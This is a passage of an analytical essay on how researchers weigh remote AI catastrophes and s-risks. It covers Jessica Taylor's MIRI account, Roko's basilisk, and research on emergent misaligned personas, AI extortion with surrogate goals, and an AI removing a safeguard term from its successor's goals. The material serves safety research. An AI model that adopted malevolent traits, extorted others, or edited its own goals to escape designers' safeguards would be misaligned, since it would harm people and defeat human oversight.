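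This is a serious problem for a research community whose members all want to be sure they personally helped. It doesn't settle whether people may care about their own part in events for other reasons. Greaves and colleagues accept that there may be strong moral reasons for Jim not to shoot. They are criticizing someone who believes she is acting purely for the benefit of others. If a researcher feels guilty because she cares about the victims, it shouldn't matter to her whose efforts spare them.

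### Heroic responsibility and Replacing Guilt

People connected with MIRI have taught two very different attitudes to this kind of burden. One, heroic responsibility, comes from Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. LessWrong's *Heroic responsibility* defines it as a responsibility to get the job done no matter what, without shifting any of it to others. In the passage it quotes, Harry tells Hermione that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault." She remains responsible, he says, even if she tells a teacher, follows the rules or tries her best.

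These are the words of a fictional boy talking about school bullies, and Yudkowsky has also written about the importance of keeping to moral rules when the stakes are high. A LessWrong discussion also titled *Heroic responsibility* offers a milder reading, using the example of an employee in a legal department who notices a problem that everyone is passing on to someone else. It isn't his job, but he goes round the department heads until somebody agrees to deal with it. Most organisations would be glad to have him, and he has taken on a task without accepting that every failure is his fault.

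The other attitude comes from Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015. He wrote the series *Replacing Guilt* to help people stop using guilt as a motive altogether. One post in the series, *Replacing guilt* (2015), describes people who feel guilty whenever they stop working before they collapse from exhaustion. In *Don't steer with guilt*, Soares compares guilt to a deterrent that we attach to the futures we want to avoid. If the deterrent works, those futures don't happen and nobody feels the guilt, so if someone feels guilty every evening, the deterrent isn't working.

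Soares rejects guilt but still thinks results are important. He writes that in the end we will be measured "only by what actually happens", which is close to Harry's view that good intentions are no excuse. They disagree about how to respond to a bad result, which Harry treats as a fault and Soares treats as information about what to try next. Soares's position shows that someone can care only about outcomes and still refuse to turn an expected loss into personal guilt.

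Heroic responsibility also has practical problems. In a comment on *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, one reader warns that people who adopt it talk themselves into bad bets. They decide that a plan would be worth trying if it had even a 1% chance of working, when the real chance is more like 0.0001%, so the plan looks 10,000 times as good as it is. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* points out that the attitude works equally well for any cause. People campaigning to get houses built and people campaigning to stop them can both resolve to do whatever it takes, and Osama bin Laden showed the same attitude when he led a jihad rather than deciding it wasn't his job.

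### When many people feel responsible

The danger grows with the number of people who feel this way. Suppose 20 researchers each consider some drastic act, such as publishing a dangerous discovery to warn the world. The act would do more harm than good, but each researcher independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it justified, and any one of them can do it alone. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. With 50 equally careful researchers, the chance that at least one acts rises to about 92%.

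The remedy is for each person to defer to the group and act only if enough of the others agree:

| Rule for the 20 researchers | Chance that the harmful act happens |
|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 64% |
| At least two must agree | 26% |
| At least three must agree | 7.5% |
| A majority must agree | about 1 in 2 billion |

Heroic responsibility makes this remedy hard to accept, since someone who believes that other people's judgement is never an excuse will feel obliged to act even when her colleagues say no. Parfit suggests a different safeguard. Because people easily deceive themselves about the effects of things they want to do, he thinks we should be strongly disposed not to kill, for instance, unless we believe that killing would make the outcome very much better. But anyone who thinks she is preventing 10^15 people from being tortured will always believe that this condition is met,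 so the safeguard is weakest for the people who expect to prevent the most harm.

Deferring to the group has drawbacks as well. The last figure in the table holds only if the researchers make their mistakes independently, but colleagues who have read the same essays may all make the same mistake. If they always agree, the chance of the harmful act is 5% under every rule, so voting doesn't reduce it. It would be better to ask people who don't share the group's assumptions.

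A group can also block a justified act. If each of the 20 has a 60% chance of recognising that a warning should go out, a majority will agree only about three times in four. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends partly on which mistake people could correct. A group that wrongly withholds a warning can often issue it later, if the danger hasn't arrived, but nobody can take back a dangerous discovery once it is public.

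## Does the weighting distort judgement?

A group that fears releasing something it can't take back has good reason to keep quiet, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from pointing out the group's mistakes. Taylor believes this happened at MIRI and helped turn a calculation about an unlikely catastrophe into a conviction that she had caused one. Her colleagues remember things differently, and psychologists have found that people can misjudge enormous harms in either direction.

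### Taylor's account

Taylor wrote two posts in 2021 about events in 2017. The earlier one, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, also discusses the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques and had close ties to MIRI. She had chosen MIRI over Google because she thought AI alignment was more important, and describes the research as great fun, at least for a time. By her account, MIRI's leaders then came to expect human-level AI sooner, and the work became very secretive. She kept noticing reasons other people weren't up to solving the alignment problem, and gradually came to see it as "uniquely my job".

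*Occupational Infohazards* says its author was "coerced" into seeing herself as extremely powerful and likely to do immense damage by default. Someone who thinks only that she is powerful may feel hopeful, but if she also thinks her power will do harm unless she is careful, she has reason to fear her own ideas.

Taylor also says it seemed useful to imagine being the person who builds the worst possible AI because, if someone might build it, picturing how that could happen might help her avoid doing it and stop others. She presents this as something the ideas under discussion implied, not something anyone told her to do. Engineers do something similar when they ask how a machine could fail. Taylor mentions that Yudkowsky, after considering such scenarios, proposed designing an AI's goals so that even their exact reversal wouldn't be extremely bad. That would guard against mistakes like the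 one that flipped the sign of GPT-2's reward.

But Taylor was imagining a person, and she wondered whether she could trust herself not to become that person. Expected value makes this question almost impossible to settle. If a researcher thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that she would ever deliberately cause a catastrophe with 10^15 victims, the expected number of victims is still 1,000. Nobody can be certain enough of her own character to reduce that number to zero.

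Secrecy made the idea harder to check. Taylor recalls that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, because open discussion might bring it sooner. Researchers weren't supposed to ask one another about their projects and had to go through an executive instead. The usual justification was that some research was an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause harm. Taylor objects that MIRI withheld the information people needed to judge both its claims and whether the secrecy was necessary. In her view, usually being unable to talk about the frightening ideas was a bigger problem than the ideas themselves.

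She left MIRI in June 2017. Three or four months later, after taking a psychedelic drug and losing three nights of sleep, she had a psychotic episode in which she believed, among other things, that she had created hell. She considers this a natural extension of thinking about AI torture at work. But she doesn't say such thinking is morally wrong, and describes her aim as "to trace causality, not blame". She lists many other influences, including a novel with a vivid description of hell, a psychiatrist's book about evil, and conversations with friends about controlling people's minds. She says the job also benefited her greatly, and she doesn't regret taking it.

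### What others disputed

Soares, who was her manager, replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but he felt misunderstood. For example, she had described him as saying that "we" must use AI to design the technology for copying a human mind into a computer. He said that by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI, and that he had offered the plan as his best concrete idea, without much confidence that it would work. He remembered regular miscommunications of this kind towards the end of her time there. Taylor thanked him and added a link to his correction.

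He also replied to her second post, in a LessWrong discussion where he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He thought she had misread his outlook and then felt pressured to adopt it. Taylor answered that she couldn't know what someone really meant, only what they said and how it was reasonable to interpret it.

Taylor remembers Soares telling her that the pieces needed to build human-level AI were probably already available, and encouraging her to work out for herself how they fitted together. She took this to mean that she could come up with a working design. In a reply that she added to *Occupational Infohazards*, Soares said he hadn't meant that the pieces were likely to be available, and hadn't expected either of them to produce a working design. He may have meant to suggest a research exercise, but it could have sounded to her like a warning that she was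 close to being able to destroy the world.

A MIRI employee criticised Taylor for presenting interpretations as facts. That is a fair reason to read her post with caution, but the employee hadn't worked there at the same time as Taylor and had no first-hand knowledge of what people told her in 2017.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a different objection in the comments on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. He thought Taylor had left out the influence of a group of friends who were hostile to MIRI, distrusted mainstream society and encouraged the use of psychedelics. He acknowledged that he didn't have hard evidence for every point and that his profession might bias him. He later talked to the man he had described as the group's central figure, who disagreed with him, and added an update saying that the man might have been less central than he had thought.

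Taylor replied that she had tried psychedelics before she knew this man well and had already begun to distrust the people around her. She thought he was only a small part of what had influenced her. She also admitted that he was a friend she wanted to protect, which had probably made her write more like a lawyer. Many readers found Alexander's comment more persuasive. By the time she wrote her second post, the comment had a score of 382 and her original post had fallen from more than 200 to 61, though these scores aren't evidence of what caused an illness.

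### What one person's testimony can show

Taylor's testimony is good evidence that a researcher can experience the weighting of remote catastrophes as a frightening judgement on herself. Even Soares accepts that she is reporting what she remembers. We can't infer from her account how often this happens, because researchers who think about the same scenarios without distress have little reason to write about their experience.

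Taylor's story also can't isolate the cause of her illness, because secrecy, a conflict at work, disturbing reading, a drug and severe loss of sleep all came within a few months. The subject of her delusions doesn't identify the cause either, since people who become psychotic often build their delusions from whatever is around them. Someone who spends her days in a church may come to believe that she is the devil, but that doesn't show that religion made her ill. Taylor's work clearly supplied the material for her belief about hell, but nobody can tell from her story whether she would have become ill without that work.

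Someone can also be distressed and still judge well, like a doctor who is upset after correctly diagnosing a fatal illness. To show that the weighting distorts judgement, we would need evidence that it leads people to assign wrong probabilities or make choices they would reject on reflection. Taylor's belief that she had created hell was plainly false, but many calm people share her earlier belief that AI torture was unlikely yet bad enough to matter.

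### Roko's basilisk

An earlier episode shows how an improbable threat can feel personal. In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a powerful and otherwise benevolent future AI might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't done enough to bring it about. The prospect of punishment was supposed to motivate people to help create it. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills anyone who looks at it, because it seems to threaten only people who have thought about it.

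The argument is weak. Once the AI exists, punishing people can't change what they did, so Roko had to rely on an unusual theory of how an agent's future choices can influence people who predict them. We can also easily imagine an AI that punishes people for helping, and there is little reason to think either AI is more likely. But as in Pascal's mugging, a terrible enough threat can make up for a tiny probability. The basilisk is also more personal than the mugger's threat, because the reader is both the victim and the person who has to act.

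Yudkowsky deleted the post, and LessWrong banned discussion of the idea for about five years. He later said that he hadn't believed Roko's argument but thought it wrong to spread something that might be an information hazard, and he called his angry reaction foolish. The ban made the idea look more dangerous than it was, and journalists were eager to cover it. In 2014, David Auerbach wrote about it in *Slate* under the title *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time*. We can't be sure, but without the ban, an obscure forum post with an unconvincing argument would probably have attracted much less attention.

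The ban also made the idea harder to refute in the place where people were most likely to worry about it. A frightened reader couldn't easily ask what was wrong with the argument, and the absence of replies could look like evidence that nobody had a rebuttal. According to *Occupational Infohazards*, MIRI was later just as cautious with some of its mathematics about threats and extortion. Some information is dangerous, so publishing everything would be a poor remedy, but a group can still show its reasoning to a trusted outsider who has no stake in the conclusion.

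### Does dread make people ignore probability?

Psychologists have tested whether people pay less attention to probability when an outcome frightens them. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical chance of losing $20 or of getting a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
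|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The probability was 99 times as high in the last column. The students would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money, but only about 1.4 times as much to avoid the shock. This is an example of probability neglect, which means reacting to how dreadful an outcome is with little regard for how likely it is. "Neglect" is a slight exaggeration, because the students would still pay more to avoid the likelier shock.

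In another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Of those certain to get their choice, 30% chose the kiss, compared with 65% of those who had only a 1% chance of getting it. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment with more than 7,000 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that tested 28 published findings. They didn't find the shift towards the kiss, and the small difference they found went the other way. This doesn't refute the electric shock result, which they didn't test, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the original paper.

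Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) found better support for the general idea in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*. People put a price on side effects of medicines, then chose between risky medicines, and between gambles with equivalent sums of money. They paid less attention to the probabilities when the outcomes were side effects, and more often simply avoided the worst one.

Fear may not be the whole explanation. In *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), McGraw, Shafir and Todorov argue that people find it easy to multiply a sum of money by a probability, but don't know how to do the same with a shock. If so, expected value calculations should help, because a researcher who estimates the number of victims has already done much to avoid probability neglect. But if fear is the cause, writing down 10^15 victims might make the neglect worse.

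None of these experiments involved probabilities close to one in a billion, and none of the participants had spent years studying the risk. The experiments show how feelings can affect a quick choice, which is some reason to distrust an immediate reaction to project A. A considered estimate might be more accurate, but it might also build on that first reaction.

### Inflated responsibility

Taylor's sense that the problem was hers alone resembles the inflated responsibility that clinicians see in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), where a person believes she has pivotal power to cause or prevent a terrible outcome. The psychologist Paul Salkovskis made responsibility central to his theory of OCD in *Obsessional-compulsive problems* (1985).

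Salkovskis started from the observation that unwanted thoughts about harm are common. Rachman and de Silva (1978), in *Abnormal and normal obsessions*, found that about 80% of people without obsessive-compulsive disorder had them too. Most people dismiss the thought that they may have left the stove on. According to Salkovskis, a person develops an obsession when she takes the thought as a sign that she will be responsible for a disaster unless she acts. She goes back to check, feels better, and there is no fire. Because she checked, she never learns that there would have been no fire anyway, so the belief survives and the next thought is just as alarming.

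This part of the theory fits remote catastrophes well. Suppose a researcher decides not to publish an idea because it might help someone build a dangerous AI. No catastrophe follows, and she may feel that her caution worked. But if the risk was one in a billion, almost certainly nothing would have happened even if she had published. A patient can leave the stove unchecked a few times and see what happens, but the researcher can't learn from ordinary experience whether her fear was reasonable. Her best protection is criticism from other people, which she loses by keeping the idea secret.

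Several experiments suggest that responsibility can cause this kind of behaviour as well as accompany it:

- Lopatka and Rachman (1995), in *Perceived responsibility and compulsive checking*, had people with OCD face situations that normally made them want to check or clean. When the experimenter took responsibility for anything that went wrong, their discomfort and their urge to check fell. Giving them more responsibility had the opposite effect, though less clearly.
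- In *Experimental manipulations of responsibility* (1995), Ladouceur and colleagues asked people without OCD to sort coloured capsules. Those who believed that their work would affect the safety of medicines hesitated and checked more than those who thought it was only practice.
- Arntz, Voncken and Goosen (2007) gave a similar task to people with OCD, people with other anxiety disorders and people with neither. In *Responsibility and obsessive-compulsive disorder*, they report that extra responsibility led to more checking and more obsessive experiences mainly in the people with OCD.

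The samples were small, and the experiments don't appear to have been replicated on the scale of *Many Labs 2*. The results also differ on whether responsibility affects everyone or mostly people who are already vulnerable. This is the crucial question for researchers, because if responsibility affects everyone, MIRI's way of talking about it could be harmful in itself, but if it mostly affects vulnerable people, the same talk might motivate most researchers and badly hurt a few.

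There are other reasons not to apply the clinical findings directly to AI researchers. Sorting capsules takes minutes rather than the decades of a research career. A researcher who believes that her work could affect how people build AI may also be right, unlike a patient who believes that her thoughts can cause a fire. Finally, Salkovskis tried to explain obsessions, not psychosis, so his theory applies at most to the intense guilt that Taylor describes and not to her delusions.

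The questionnaires have a similar problem. In *Responsibility attitudes and interpretations are characteristic of obsessive compulsive disorder*, Salkovskis and colleagues (2000) measured inflated responsibility by asking people whether they agreed with a list of statements, including that failing to prevent a disaster is as bad as making it happen, and that we should always try to prevent a possible harm, however unlikely it seems. The first is the premise Williams calls negative responsibility, and the second is close to fanaticism about losses. A calm philosopher could agree with both and get a high score, so the score doesn't distinguish a moral conviction from a symptom.

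In *Cognitive Therapy for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (1994), van Oppen and Arntz describe a common treatment in which patients break a feared disaster into steps and multiply the probabilities. To use invented figures, a man who fears that his cigarette will burn the house down might accept that he fails to put it out one time in 100, that it then lands on something flammable one time in 100, and that nobody notices in time one time in 10. The chance of a fire is then one in 100,000, far lower than it felt, and he can stop worrying. A researcher can do the same calculation, arrive at one in a billion, and find no relief because she then multiplies by 10^15 victims. The therapy depends on patients treating a small enough probability as negligible, which she can't do if she follows expected value.

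### What surveys could add

No adequate survey from 2025 or 2026 of mental health among AI safety workers is available to show whether Taylor's experience is unusual. It would need standard clinical questions, a comparison with people in similar jobs, and a way to reach workers who don't feel strongly about the subject.

Reaching those workers matters because uneven response rates can distort the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 workers are severely distressed. If 60% of the distressed workers answer a survey and only 20% of the others do, 60 of the 240 respondents will be distressed. The measured rate would be 25%, when the true rate is 10%. The survey could instead underestimate the rate if distressed people have left the field, as Taylor had, or fear that an honest answer will harm their careers.

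Even an accurate high rate wouldn't show that the work was the cause. People who already worry a lot may be more likely to take an interest in catastrophes. AI safety workers also have ordinary troubles such as insecure funding and long hours, and some fear extinction rather than s-risks.

### The charge that ordinary judgement neglects scale

People who use expected value can reply that untrained judgement is worse. In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that our feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of people at risk, which psychologists call scope neglect. On this view, calculation corrects our feelings, even if it seems cold.

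The best-known evidence comes from Desvousges and colleagues (1993). In *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, they asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so people would pay on average only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

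This doesn't mean people are completely indifferent to numbers. Respondents also read that the birds were a small percentage of the population, about 2% even in the largest case, which may have made the three problems seem equally minor. Many other surveys have found that people will pay more for larger benefits, though usually much less than in proportion. Someone who would pay $80 for 2,000 birds also may not have the $8,000 that a proportional payment for 200,000 would require.

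Similar results for human lives are harder to explain by a lack of money. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) report asking people to judge aid programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees. People considered the programme more valuable in a camp of 11,000 than in one of 250,000, where those saved were a smaller share of the refugees. Judging by proportion in this way could lead someone to overlook the vast unhappy minority in Althaus and Gloor's mostly happy future.

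People can also disagree sharply about the same small risk. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, let people bid for insurance against small financial losses. When the chance of a loss was 1%, many bid nothing, as if the chance were zero, which matches the research that Wilkinson cites. Others bid far more than the expected loss. A researcher frightened by a small risk and an outsider who laughs at her could therefore both be wrong.

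A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of neglect might combine. In the shock experiment, a roughly hundredfold drop in probability reduced what people would pay by 30%. In the bird survey, a hundredfold rise in the number of birds increased it by 10%. The same rates are unlikely to hold for projects A and B, but if they did, A's probability, which is a billion times lower than B's, would reduce the reaction to about a fifth. The number of victims is 10^11 times higher, which would increase the reaction by a factor of about 1.7. Project A would then feel about a third as important as B, although by expected value it is a hundred times as important.

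| How the researcher compares the projects | Importance of A relative to B |
|---|---|
| Feelings about both probability and scale | about 1/3 |
| Full number of victims, but feelings about probability | about 20 billion |
| Full number of victims and correct probability | 100 |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show that correcting just one of two opposing errors can make a judgement far worse. A researcher can easily multiply by 10^15 because that number is given in the scenario. She has to estimate the probability herself, and a vivid scenario can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. Calculating expected value is a good remedy for scope neglect only if there is a separate check on the probability estimate.

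### A study that could separate the explanations

Taylor's story is consistent with at least four explanations. Dread may have distorted her estimates, responsibility may have made ordinary estimates unbearable, secrecy may have kept people from noticing mistakes, or the field may attract people who are already vulnerable. An experiment could test the first three if it used a risk with a known probability.

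Participants could study a diagram of an imaginary control system with three safeguards. Each safeguard fails independently one time in 100, so all three fail together one time in a million. The experimenters would ask how likely a total failure is and how much of a fixed budget to spend on a fourth safeguard. They would then vary three things at random:

- A total failure would cost a day's data, injure 1,000 people or injure a million.
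- The participant would decide alone or as one of five people whose answers count equally.
- After a first answer, the participant would either discuss it with an outside engineer or have to keep it confidential, and would then answer again.

Because the correct probability never changes, the experimenters could tell an error from a difference in values. The explanations predict different results:

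| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Dread distorts probability | Estimates rise as the harm gets worse |
| Responsibility drives overreaction | Estimates stay the same, but people who decide alone spend more and check more |
| Secrecy preserves mistakes | Errors shrink after discussion but persist when people keep quiet |
| People neglect scale | Spending hardly changes between 1,000 and a million injuries |

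Some people might spend more when they decide alone because they believe that individuals are specially responsible for their own decisions. The experimenters should therefore ask participants about their moral views beforehand, and separately about their factual beliefs, such as whether a disaster is likely if they do nothing. This would also avoid the problem with the clinical questionnaire.

The study would need about 400 people deciding alone and 400 deciding in groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect of responsibility (a fifth of a standard deviation). There may not be enough willing AI safety researchers, so most participants would have to be engineers or students, with a smaller group of researchers for comparison. For ethical reasons, the scenarios should stop well short of torture, and participants should be free to leave at any time. These limits mean the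 study would probably underestimate the effect of the most disturbing ideas.

Testing whether the field attracts vulnerable people would take longer. Researchers could survey people about to start jobs in AI safety and people about to start similar jobs elsewhere, then survey both groups every six months for several years, including anyone who leaves. If 20% of the AI safety group were severely distressed before they started and 20% were two years later, the job probably wasn't the cause. If the figure rose from 10% to 20% while the other group stayed at 10%, the job would be a much more likely explanation. The survey should also record sleep, drug use, working hours and how freely people can discuss their work, since Taylor and her critics disagree about how much these contributed.

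## Should research plans use such reasoning?

A research group can take an astronomically bad outcome seriously without devoting itself to preventing it. The outcome can enter a plan in at least four ways:

- As the goal: the group chooses whatever work most reduces the chance of the outcome.
- As a design constraint: the group pursues another goal but avoids designs that could easily go wrong in this way.
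- As a reason to withhold or stop work: the group gives up a result, or a whole project, that might contribute to the outcome.
- As one consideration among several: the outcome counts, but its size can't decide the matter alone.

### Making the catastrophe the goal

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small charity that aims to reduce s-risks from advanced AI. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. Most of its current research is in two programmes, one on the characters that language models adopt and one on bargaining between AIs.

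The first programme studies how training produces traits such as spitefulness and sadism, and how to prevent them. Its researchers worked on the original emergent misalignment paper and led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the model. In one test, they trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still used capitals. The instruction probably makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. A later study listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk found that prompts resembling the instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait.

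The Center on Long-Term Risk had narrowed this programme to malevolent characters by mid-2026, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* is mainly concerned with the deliberate creation of suffering, including cruelty unrelated to conflict. In 2017, Daniel thought evil intent was only a tiny part of the danger. The experiments on emergent misalignment are a reason to reconsider that view, but the change also shows how much this kind of plan depends on its estimates. A group that wants to minimise expected suffering has to work on whichever route contributes most to it, and a few surprising experiments can change how the routes rank.

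The bargaining programme is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that make all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource before either can see what the other has done. The aim is to make the resulting conflict less destructive without requiring the two sides to agree on a fair split.

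One method is a surrogate goal. In the earlier example, an AI gains 10 units when a rival gives in to a threat and loses 50 when it has to carry the threat out. If the rival cares about simulated people, it could adopt a policy of responding to a threat to burn a warehouse of blank paper exactly as it would to a threat to torture them. The rival would still give in nine times out of ten. If the threatening AI loses only 40 units by burning the paper, its average gain rises from 4 units to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so it prefers to threaten the paper. One threat in ten still fails, but the AI then burns paper instead of torturing anyone.

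The researchers concede that advanced AIs will probably adopt such improvements by default, since everyone benefits, but they worry that someone will rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed all humans, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this problem by allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

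A reader of the agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work all this out for themselves, and what we could learn about them from tests on current models. The reply was that AI safety researchers commonly study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones, and that the large stakes justify making a likely good outcome even likelier. The reply also conceded that this wouldn't be very compelling to someone who didn't already share the group's priorities.

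To see why, suppose (the figures are invented) there is one chance in 1,000 that AIs will have a conflict that would harm 10^15 victims unless they use a safe Pareto improvement. Suppose also that the programme can remove a hundredth of the risk that they fail to use one.

| Chance that AIs would use one anyway | Remaining risk | Expected victims spared |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 20,000 | 500 million |
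| 99.99% | 1 in 10 million | 1 million |

In the second row, the programme has exactly the same value as project A. Nobody can tell from today's models whether 95% or 99.99% is closer to the truth.

The work could also backfire. An AI that expects to lose less from conflict may demand more. Training models to keep their options open could make them delay commitments that would have helped. CLR separately researches when its interventions would be safe to carry out, but much of that research isn't public, so outsiders can't easily check the reasoning.

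Some of its researchers have even developed an argument for different priorities. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its publications, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues propose setting aside the consequences we are clueless about. In one version, a group first sets aside everyone for whom it can't say which option is better, then decides based on everyone else. If it can't tell whether project A would help or harm distant victims, it should ignore them and fund project B, which is certain to spare 10^4 people now. This supplies the missing reason to give more weight to foreseeable effects. The main objection is that the method can rank options in a circle, though Kollin and colleagues argue that it can still avoid money pumps. They conclude that it favours helping people in the near term.

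### Pursuing something easier to see

Someone who wants to prevent s-risks can choose a more immediate aim. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Ajantaival (2025) recommends working on "positive proxies", which are desirable conditions that also make s-risks less likely, such as better cooperation between groups and wider moral concern. He credits Magnus Vinding, who writes on reducing suffering, with the idea of judging policies by their effects on measurable proxies for future suffering.

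Part of his case is psychological. People find it easier to work on concrete tasks that they can control and finish, but reducing s-risks is abstract and endless. Researchers also can't see when they have succeeded, because the catastrophe would almost certainly not have happened anyway. By contrast, a researcher who helps two rival laboratories agree on a safety test can see that she has achieved something. She can also recruit colleagues who have never heard of s-risks but want fewer accidents.

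Ajantaival also expects risk factors to make one another worse, as smoking and a poor diet can. Suppose the chance of an s-risk is one in a million when no risk factor is present, and each of three factors multiplies it by ten. With all three present, the chance is one in 1,000, and removing one lowers it by 0.09 percentage points. If only that factor were present, removing it would lower the chance by 0.0009 points, a hundredth as much. He therefore suggests keeping many factors at fairly safe levels rather than eliminating one. DiGiovanni argues that broad approaches like this have more ways to backfire than a targeted project, because they affect many features of the future at once.

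Ajantaival accepts that people who study s-risks don't agree on the best proxies. He cites Vinding's reply to cluelessness, which is that we often can't predict outcomes but can still recognise good strategies, as in games, business and politics. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because chess players know which strategies work from the results of millions of games, while nobody has seen even one civilisation reach the end of the period that s-risk researchers are trying to influence.

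A proxy can also replace the aim it was supposed to serve. Ajantaival's list of promising proxies begins with building a larger movement of people who want to reduce s-risks. Membership is easy to count, and a growing movement could look successful for decades without making any catastrophe less likely. Better cooperation is a safer choice because it is worth having for its own sake, even if it turns out to have no effect on s-risks.

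### Keeping a design away from the catastrophe

Some researchers want to build useful AI, and worry about s-risks only as something their design must avoid. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* gives Yudkowsky's principle for them: a design for advanced AI should be far from any design that would produce a hyperexistential catastrophe. This means an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

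Let V be a function that scores every possible future according to human values. An AI built to maximise V differs only by a minus sign from one that maximises −V, which would use the same knowledge to seek out the futures we consider worst. A sign error, as in the GPT-2 accident, could therefore turn the first into the second. Even without an error, if other agents can extort concessions from the AI, they could use the minimum of V to identify the most effective threat.

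One apparent solution is to add a decoy. The designers give the AI the function U = V + W, where W makes some harmless event the worst possible one. In Yudkowsky's example, the event is a particular meaningless number appearing on a piece of paper. If the sign of U flips, the AI covers the universe with such paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. Anyone who wants to extort something from the AI will also threaten to produce such paper.

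The decoy fails because the AI can reason about its own design. Nobody would write the number on paper if the AI's goals didn't count that as bad, so the AI's best way to prevent the event is to remove W from the next version of itself. After that, a flipped sign would again make it pursue the worst futures. The designers could instead choose an event that would sometimes happen anyway, such as an unusual arrangement of dust. Deleting W wouldn't prevent such an event, so the AI would have a reason to keep W. But the designers would have to set the event's importance carefully. It must be bad enough that an AI with a flipped sign would pursue it instead of the worst futures, yet an AI that maximises expected value might then spend nearly all its resources on preventing remote chances of it, which is a form of Pascal's mugging.

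CLR's surrogate goals resemble this decoy but are more likely to survive. The rival in the earlier example has a reason to keep caring about the paper, because if it stopped, the next threat would be against the simulated people. It also only has to respond to both threats in the same way, rather than revise its values as a whole.

Yudkowsky prefers an early AI that performs limited tasks and never contains a full description of human values. It would avoid any side effects its operators hadn't approved. Since it has no information about which futures are worse than death, flipping the sign of its goal can't make it pursue them. If it learns from examples, the people labelling them can label death and everything worse simply as "bad".

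He doesn't think designers can keep a similar distance from extinction. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it, because removing a few internal limits could be enough. A calculator that gives 34 is likewise very close to one that gives −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. But a fate worse than death would take a more specific goal, since most simple goals would only lead an AI to kill us. Designers may therefore be able to stay well away from that fate without giving up much.

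Two readers raise serious problems in their comments. One points out that an AI forced to choose between extinction and something worse would have no preference, and wouldn't understand why a dying person in terrible pain might ask for help to die. The other doubts that anyone could teach an AI what people value without also teaching it what they hate, because to learn that people value freedom from pain, it has to compare that state with pain.

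The second problem has become harder since Yudkowsky proposed the principle. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including detailed descriptions of torture and hell. Developers can still keep such descriptions out of the goals they train a model to pursue, but they can't assume the model lacks the information.

The first problem is partly arithmetic. Let f be the chance that a sign error makes an AI with full human values pursue the worst outcome. Let c be the chance that a limited AI has to choose between extinction and that outcome, and suppose it then picks at random. The limited AI's chance of choosing the worst outcome is c/2, so it is safer in this respect if f is greater than c/2. If f is one in a million and c is one in ten million, the limited AI's risk is 20 times lower.

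Both designs risk the same catastrophe, so the designers only need to know which risk is greater. They don't need to know exactly how large f and c are, or whether the worst outcome has 10^15 victims or 10^35. This changes if the limited design is also much less useful. If it were 0.1 percentage points more likely to fail to prevent human extinction, for example, the designers would need the disputed numbers to weigh extinction against torture.

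### Withholding or stopping work

A constraint lets a project continue in a different form, but sometimes researchers have to consider abandoning the project. In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters thought the work would help people recognise dangerous viruses in nature, while critics feared that an infected worker could start a pandemic.

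Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread widely. They started from about two infections per 1,000 years of work in a high-security laboratory and gave each infection a 5% to 60% chance of causing a pandemic. The resulting pandemic risk is about 0.01% to 0.1% for each year one laboratory does such work. Using their estimates of how deadly the virus might be, they calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year.

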